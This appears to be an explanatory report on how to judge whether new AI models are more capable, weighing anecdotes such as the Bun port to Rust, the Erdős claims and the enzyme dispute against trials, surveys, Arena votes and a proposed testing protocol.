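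One answer from each model is weak evidence, but a few more help a lot. If two equally good models each tried a task three times and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would come from the newer model by chance one time in 20. With five attempts each and five successes in total, all five would come from the newer model one time in 252.

Differences in the surrounding software can also mislead users about which capabilities are new. Mollick was amazed by how easily Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned a spreadsheet into an interactive financial dashboard, but he attributed much of that ease to its convenient interface, since GPT-4 had long had a code tool with more features.

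### The Bun port

Some users give a new model a job far larger than the items in most benchmarks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

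Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked in parallel. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for faults. Bun's existing tests, with more than a million checks, showed what still didn't work. The tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents could use them unchanged. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

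Sumner accepted the new code on 14 May 2026, 11 days after he started, once every test passed on all six platforms. Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found convincing evidence that it already ran on the Rust version.

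wesl reports in *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* that on 5 May, after people had noticed the unfinished code and complained, Sumner told them there was a "very high chance" that he would throw it all away. The public therefore knew about the attempt before anyone knew whether it would succeed, which is unusual for a demonstration.

The port shows that AI agents can carry out a job of this size over many days when they have a very good test suite and an expert to guide them. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents ran commands that interfered with one another's changes, and he had to have the instructions rewritten. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, and says his team would never have spent that long on it. The agents therefore made the port worth doing, but we can't tell whether an earlier model would have failed, because nobody gave one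 the same job with the same set-up.

### The winter of 2025–26

Many programmers reported a leap in AI coding ability in the winter of 2025–26 that general indices barely showed. LeadDev quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the November and December releases the tipping point for AI-written code. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) presents the account of a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades.

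The more useful accounts name a specific job. Willison collected several of them:

- Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, gave them complex tasks that he thought would take him months. He was trying to make the models fail, and they kept succeeding.
- Paul Ford, who once ran a software firm, converted a large and awkward set of data for a friend. He estimated that he would have charged $350,000 for the job in 2021.
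- Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, built a lighting design program for an audience of three people in a few days.
- The computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks.

These accounts support different claims. Ashworth could have written his program himself, but without the model it would never have been worth his time. An expert had tried Knuth's problem and not yet solved it, so it is a better candidate for a newly possible task, though Knuth's account doesn't say whether anyone had tried it with earlier models. Ashworth could compare the model with his own earlier impressions, because he had checked the tools from time to time for two years and thought they were garbage each time.

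Martin Alderson asked whether Opus 4.5 was as large a leap as GPT-4, but one that standard evaluations couldn't measure. GPT-4 was obviously better than GPT-3.5 at answering almost any question. By late 2025, he thought, people could no longer learn much about a model by chatting with it. At first he noticed no difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. After using Opus 4.5 for longer, he realised he could leave it working for an hour or more without having to stop and correct it, and he guessed that it could work about five times as long before going wrong.

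Alderson suspected that few benchmarks, if any, measure this. In a benchmark, a model usually works alone and either passes or fails, whereas Alderson plans with the model, watches its work and interrupts when something looks wrong. Two models may both finish the job, but one that needs a single correction an hour leaves him much freer to do other things than one that needs five. METR's 50% time horizon, on which Opus 4.5 set a record, should capture part of this change.

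### When users see no gain

Other users found little improvement in newer models. In spring 2025, the founder of a start-up that used AI models to look for security flaws in large programs reported almost no progress since the previous summer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly improved the start-up's results, and its own internal tests began to saturate. Since then, scores on SWE-bench had kept rising, but only two later Claude models had helped, and only slightly. Founders in other industries said much the same.

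The work required a model to find its way around a program too large to read at once, work out what the program needed to protect, and find where that protection failed. Public security tests at the time mostly used isolated pieces of code or small applications. The models kept reporting harmless imperfections even after the company told them to report only flaws that an attacker could reach.

Cheating on benchmarks can't easily explain the whole gap, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 53% to 44%, on a private set of questions kept by the search company Kagi. Another developer of security tools had seen the same lack of progress but suspected that OpenAI's reasoning models needed different prompts. If so, part of the problem was in the software around the models. Models later got better at security work. In an online discussion of Willison's talk in May 2026, one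 commenter described a big turning point for security researchers that spring, when AISI was also measuring large gains. Another commenter found that the latest models still struggled to build a game.

GPT-5 also disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Goedecke recalls a very negative mood and a consensus that the model was weak. Three months later, he considered it very strong for agentic programming and preferred its variant GPT-5-Codex to Sonnet 4.5, which was faster but solved fewer of his hard problems.

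Epoch AI found that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was comparable to GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's (about 5.2 doublings), and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's (about 4.6 doublings). Epoch AI also compared benchmark scores, but it mostly picked benchmarks the earlier model had struggled with, so those comparisons were likely to show large gains for both models.

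Both judgements of GPT-5 could be right because they were based on comparisons with different earlier models. Epoch AI compared it with a model from 2023, while most users had already tried several better ones, including OpenAI's own o3. Users who moved from o3 to GPT-5 saw only the last part of the gain, and those who mainly asked questions in a chat window would have missed the improvement in agentic work that changed Goedecke's mind.

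Goedecke offers another reason why progress might seem to stop. He would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s, so later programs would all seem equally strong to him if he had no other way to measure them. People may likewise stop noticing gains once models surpass them. But a real plateau would feel the same, so this argument can explain a lack of excitement but doesn't show that models are still improving.

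### How the choice of task decides what people see

Even a uniform improvement can look very different to different users. Suppose a new model's log-odds of success are two units higher than the old model's on every task, and four users each try 20 tasks.

| Tasks the user brings | Old model's success rate | New model's success rate | Extra successes in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 99.7% | 0.3 |
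| Moderately hard | 50% | 88% | 7.6 |
| Just out of reach | 10% | 45% | 7.0 |
| Far out of reach | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1 |

The first and last users will probably see no change. The second will find the new model much more reliable, and the third may say that it can do things the old one couldn't. Willison may have been in the first group during his weekend with Opus 4.5, and the security start-up may have been in the last. Uneven progress adds to these differences.

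Ball describes very experienced programmers who call coding agents useless because an agent failed to make an edit, chose a strange name for a function or didn't run the tests. But he has seen an agent finish work that would have taken him days. An agent that often makes small mistakes could give both impressions, depending on whether the user judges each step or the finished program.

### Prompts that used to fail

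In November 2025, Willison asked developers to publish examples of prompts that failed on earlier models and succeed on a new one. He said that a prompt that failed on Sonnet 4.5 and succeeds on Opus 4.5 would excite him more than a gain of a few points on a benchmark. With such examples, users wouldn't have to rely so much on their own choice of tasks.

Developers have come close to this, though not as the regular practice that Willison asked for. Five days before his post, OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and claimed that it could complete tasks that "would have previously failed" because the model ran out of room for its working record. The passage that Willison quotes mentions complex code restructuring and long agent runs but gives no prompts or results. The claimed gain also came from compaction, a feature that condenses the record as it fills up, and Claude Code already did something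 similar. OpenAI's later investigation of ARC-AGI-3 identified a specific game that went from failure to success, but the comparison was between two set-ups for the same model, not between two models.

Outside evaluators have sometimes published better comparisons of old and new models than developers have. AISI reported how many times Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each attempted the same simulated attack and how far they got. A developer could do the same for ordinary tasks by publishing the prompt, the harness, the grading rule and the results of five or more attempts with each model. The developer would still choose which tasks to show, so readers could learn little from the examples about how often the new model is better.

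Publishing the prompts could contaminate later models, but it wouldn't affect the original comparison, because both models already exist. Anyone could repeat the comparison while the old model remained available, though that may not be long. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Pro, it planned to retire GPT-5 Pro after 90 days.

### Studies of informal testing

Researchers have begun to study how people test models informally, a practice that Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) call "vibe-testing" in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users recruited through social media, so the results describe keen users better than users in general. 82% had tested models with their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what they expected from its benchmark scores. The most common criteria for judging answers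 were correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with the person's way of working (41%).

Itzhak and colleagues also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They concluded that people adapt the task they set and how they judge the answer. Earlier research had covered parts of this. VibeCheck (2024) measures differences in style that matter to users as a group, and Vibe Checker (2025) supplements coding tasks with instructions that a program can check.

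To test whether personal choices change the result, Itzhak and colleagues had a language model rewrite short programming problems for four invented users, from a beginning student to an advanced developer. If only one of two models solved a problem, that model won. Otherwise, AI judges picked a winner on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what that user cared about. The researchers used a neutral rewording of each problem as a control. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won on one set of problems.

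| Opponent and user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, tended to give long, tutor-like explanations, while GPT-5.1 gave short solutions. The judges therefore thought the weaker model suited a beginner better until the prompt made clear who was asking.

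It is less certain that real users would agree. Six graduate students compared some of the same answers and agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original problems. They agreed less often on the rewritten problems, but the sample was too small to be conclusive, so part of the shift may come from the AI judges' preferences. The experiment also used single questions and answers, while many of the winter's enthusiastic reports came from people who had worked with an agent for hours.

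The results show how users choose between models that can both do a task. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons for the beginner, so it was the only model to solve the problem in at most 3% of cases. It won 91% for the advanced developer, so GPT-OSS-20B was the only solver in at most 9%. The two models therefore both succeeded or both failed on at least 88% of the problems, and style decided most of the comparisons. Researchers could also look for newly possible tasks in users' own work, but they would need to pick jobs that the older model fails repeatedly and judge the new model's answers mainly on correctness.

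## What anecdotal reports can and cannot show

A single success shows only that a new model can do a job at least occasionally, and only if somebody has checked the result. It doesn't show that the model does such jobs reliably, that the previous model couldn't, or that the new one is more capable in general, though people who hear about an impressive result tend to draw several of these conclusions at once. Sometimes one success is enough, as when Donald Knuth needed one solution to his open problem and the Bun team needed one working port.

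Showing that a model can do a task reliably takes much more evidence than showing that it can do it at all. A user who plans one attempt and sees it succeed can rule out success rates below 5% with 95% confidence. If the user instead kept trying until something worked and doesn't say how many attempts it took, the success shows only that the rate is above zero. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 successes in a row.

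Readers can't judge whether a model improves on the previous one without knowing the previous model's success rate on the same task, and few reports include that rate. Drawing a conclusion about general capability requires many tasks, chosen without looking at the results.

### Successes that people post and failures that they don't

Suppose 1,000 people each try a task once, using a model with a 1% success rate on it. About ten succeed and 990 fail. If only those who succeed post their results, readers see about ten accurate reports of success and no reports of failure.

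The picture is still distorted if some people do post failures:

odds of success among posts = true odds of success × (chance of posting a success / chance of posting a failure)

If users are 100 times as likely to post a success as a failure, about half of the posts about a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will report success. For a model that succeeds on 50% of attempts, about 99% of posts will.

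The bias can also run the other way. Once people expect a model to succeed, its failures become more interesting to report. If a model succeeds 99% of the time and users are 100 times as likely to post a failure as a success, about half of the posts report failure. The mix of posts can therefore be the same for an almost useless model and an almost perfect one.

The number of success stories also depends on how many people try. If 500 people attempt the task before a release and 5,000 afterwards, successes rise from about five to about 50 even if the new model is no better. This could explain some of the excitement of winter 2025–26, when many programmers tried coding agents for the first time.

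The most striking anecdotes can come from a small minority of users. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI had increased the value of their work. Seven claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions, while the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR could examine public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain. If only those seven had written posts, readers would have seen only claims of tenfold gains. The survey also has a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

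### The Erdős problems of October 2025

A report can also misstate how a model reached a correct result. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

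The list belongs to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős problems. According to The Decoder, he explained that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing publications that solved the problems. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own, which is a harsh description of a successful literature search. The model had found solutions that the list's maintainer had missed, and Sellke's wording was consistent with that. Weil made the serious error when he changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which made a search look like a series of proofs.

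Running the model again without internet access would have only partly separated the two, because a model may remember a published proof from its training.

The false report that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems was a poor guide to what models would soon do. Physics World reports that a user later solved Erdős problem 1196 by prompting a language model directly. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* claimed that several Erdős problems that had been open for decades were being solved each month. Anthropic sells the models concerned, but GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on FrontierMath Erdős are also evidence of progress. The false report was therefore no reason to dismiss later claims without checking them.

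### The enzyme dispute

Credit is harder to assign when the earlier work is unpublished. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a microbial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem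 repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named this enzyme's family ART and found it in large viruses that infect bacteria.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude, which it had used regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Mestre's work contributed to the result.

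The evidence that an agent spotted the pattern during the search is fairly good. Yoon and colleagues say that the session transcripts show Claude Mythos 5 examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. But a transcript can't show why a model focused on one pattern rather than another, so it can't rule out an influence from training.

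It would help to rerun the search with a model that Anthropic trained before Mestre's team made its discovery. If the older model also found the pattern, Claude wouldn't have needed the team's work, but the search would no longer be evidence of a new ability. If the older model failed, the newer one might be more capable or might have relied on leaked information about the discovery. A cleaner test would be to hide invented repeat patterns in a DNA database and check which models find them, since no leak could reveal those patterns.

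The dispute about credit also distracted from how preliminary the result is. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and Scripps News quotes a geneticist who points out that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. People chose the enzyme family and did the laboratory work. The defensible claim is that Claude did a search that would take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and found a promising lead that another team already had.

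### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Users can also be wrong about whether a model helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that tested this. The participants were 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

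The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

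The 95% confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is not overwhelming. There is much stronger evidence that they misjudged its effect, because even +2% is 22 points from what they believed.

Developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Everyday users are in the same position, and they may also mistake ease for speed. A participant in METR's later study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

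Becker and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to other settings or to later models, and all the models in the trial came out before Opus 4.5. In a report on its own staff, Anthropic (2025) adds that the trial used large projects that the developers knew very well, and that its engineers choose not to give Claude work like this. It suggests that its engineers have learned what to delegate, which the trial didn't account for. But the developers in the trial were free to ignore AI even on tasks where it was allowed, so they could have avoided most of the slowdown if they had known when AI would cause it. Anthropic's explanation holds only if its engineers are better at judging when AI will help, which is possible, since fewer than half of the developers had used the trial's code editor before.

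### What a trial can miss

METR started a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

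Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two more that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. This is likely, but developers withheld tasks according to how much they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and others ran several agents at once and found it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

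METR is considering several other designs. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the work becomes less realistic. If researchers assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, developers can't withhold individual tasks, but more of them may refuse to join. Newly possible tasks are a problem for any such trial, because the developers working without AI may never finish them.

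### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. These are self-reports from employees of the company that makes Claude. The average is also less precise than it looks, because the question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered only five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of those ranges, respondents' actual estimates could average anywhere from 17% to 37%.

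Most of the examples are tasks that nobody had thought worth the time, such as dashboards, documentation and small repairs. People could have done them without AI, and the examples don't show that earlier models couldn't. A backend engineer who used Claude to build a complex user interface gave stronger evidence, saying, "I would not have been able to do it". The job was newly possible for that engineer, although a specialist could have done it long before.

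A speed-up ratio can't describe such work properly. It divides the time a task takes without AI by the time it takes with AI:

speed-up = time without AI / time with AI

If a person could never have done a task without AI, the speed-up can't be calculated, because there is no time without AI to compare against. If the person could have done it but never would have, that time is a guess about something that didn't happen, and a large guess can dominate the result. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the work is no faster, the overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9. If the website would have taken 300 times as long, the speed-up is 30.9 for the same week's work.

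In a note on how people change their mix of tasks, METR (2026) shows how to put limits on the real gain. Under simplifying assumptions,

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those the person chooses once AI is available. The speed-up on old tasks understates the benefit of AI because it leaves out the gain from switching to work that AI has made faster. The speed-up on new tasks overstates the benefit because it assumes the person would have done that work without AI, however long it took.

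In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents and makes code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between the two tasks.

| Output in one day | Documents | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 0.8 |
| With AI | 4 | 4 |

The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by a factor of 2.24, which lies between the two speed-ups.

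There is no upper limit when a new task was impossible before, because the speed-up on new tasks is undefined. The limits also assume that people know how much AI helps them with each task, but the developers in the first trial did not.

Whether people would have done a task by hand is still evidence of how much it was worth to them. Sumner estimates that Claude made the Bun port about a hundred times faster. But his team would never have done it by hand, so the port must have been worth less to them than the three years of an engineer's work it would have taken.

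### Surveys of a developer's own staff

When tests saturate, AI developers sometimes ask their own staff how much a new model helps and publish the answers in its system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. METR notes that the surveys in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the card for Claude Mythos reports a poll of 130 people on Slack.

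A small survey can miss a sizable minority view. Even if none of 19 randomly chosen employees thought that a model could do a colleague's job, up to 15% of the whole staff might think so. Surveying 130 people instead would reduce the random error by a factor of about 2.6, but it wouldn't help if most of them overestimate the model in the same way.

METR's survey suggests that the wording of a question also affects the answers. Respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because AI made them easy, and so overestimate the gain. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the trial, or they may have been overcorrecting.

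Surveys that agree may share the same error. METR's median gain of about 2 for March 2026 is consistent with the survey in the Opus 4.6 card, but both rely on people's impressions. METR's respondents put their gain a year earlier at 1.3 and expected 2.5 a year later. This steady rise could reflect better models or a general belief that models are improving.

Staff surveys have one strength as evidence about safety. Employees use new models on difficult work before anyone else, and if they tend to overestimate a model, their judgement that it still can't do something is more credible. But the company may want that answer, because it makes the model easier to release. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity as well, and asking about value instead of speed. To learn about improvement over the last model, a company would also have to ask about both models at the same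 time, preferably after staff had used them on similar work.

### Pooled votes

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects judgements from the public on a much larger scale. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time.

Blind voting between models' answers avoids two faults of social media posts, because voters don't know which model they are judging and losses count as well as wins. But a vote records which answer someone preferred, and voters may not be able to check whether an answer to a hard question is right. They also submit few tasks that take hours.

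A new ability can have little effect on a model's rating. Suppose a new model can do tasks that its predecessor can't, and these make up 2% of all the tasks visitors submit. If the new model wins every vote on those tasks and the two models split the remaining votes evenly, it wins 51% of all votes, a lead of 7 rating points.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large developers had an unfair advantage on Arena because they could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

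Arena replied that private testing was open to all developers and that versions of a model really do differ, so choosing the best one can yield a model that people like more. The best version's lead may be partly luck and partly real. Fresh votes on the public version would remove the luck, but not the advantage of a developer that had tuned its model to voters' tastes. A model that voters like better may also still be unable to do any new task.

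### A protocol for checking a claim

A user or a small team can avoid most of these faults with a modest experiment:

1. Before trying the new model, write down the tasks, the number of attempts and what counts as success. Include tasks that the old model can already do, because tasks chosen only from its failures exaggerate the gain through regression to the mean.
2. Run the old and new models in the same harness, with the same tools and budget, and start each attempt from a clean copy of the files.
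3. Make at least ten attempts at each task with each model.
4. Remove the models' names, shuffle the results and have someone grade them without knowing which model produced which.
5. Publish all the results, including those for tasks where nothing changed and tasks that turned out to be faulty.

The table shows invented results for five tasks. The p-value comes from a two-sided Fisher's exact test. It is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good and their combined number of successes stayed the same.

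| Task | Old model | New model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.65 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 |
| E | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.14 |
| All tasks | 22 of 50 | 25 of 50 | |

For task A, there are 15,504 ways to place five successes among 20 attempts, and in 252 of them all five belong to the new model. The two-sided p-value also includes the 252 ways in which all five belong to the old model, so it is 2 × 252 / 15,504, or about 0.03.

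A post about task A alone would suggest a breakthrough, and one about task E alone would suggest a decline. The totals show a small gain that could easily be due to chance. Only the full table shows that the new model may have gained one ability and become less reliable at something else.

Even task A's result could be luck, because testing five tasks gives five chances for a striking result. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, and task A's p-value is above the resulting 0.01. The simplest remedy is to treat the first round as a search for candidates and run task A again with 20 fresh attempts for each model. If the new model really succeeds half the time and the old one never does, the second round has a 99% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, compared with 62% for ten attempts each.

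This would establish a difference, but a newly possible task also requires the old model's success rate to be close to zero. If the old model failed all 30 attempts from both rounds, that would put its success rate below about 10%. Putting it below 5% takes 59 failures in a row, so it makes sense to give the old model more attempts than the new one.

At $5 an attempt and $2 a check, as in the earlier examples, the first round costs $700 and the second $280. Someone who has already seen a new model do something remarkable can start more cheaply, by giving the old model the same task ten times for $70. If the old model's success rate is 20%, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one checked success is enough to show that the task was already possible.
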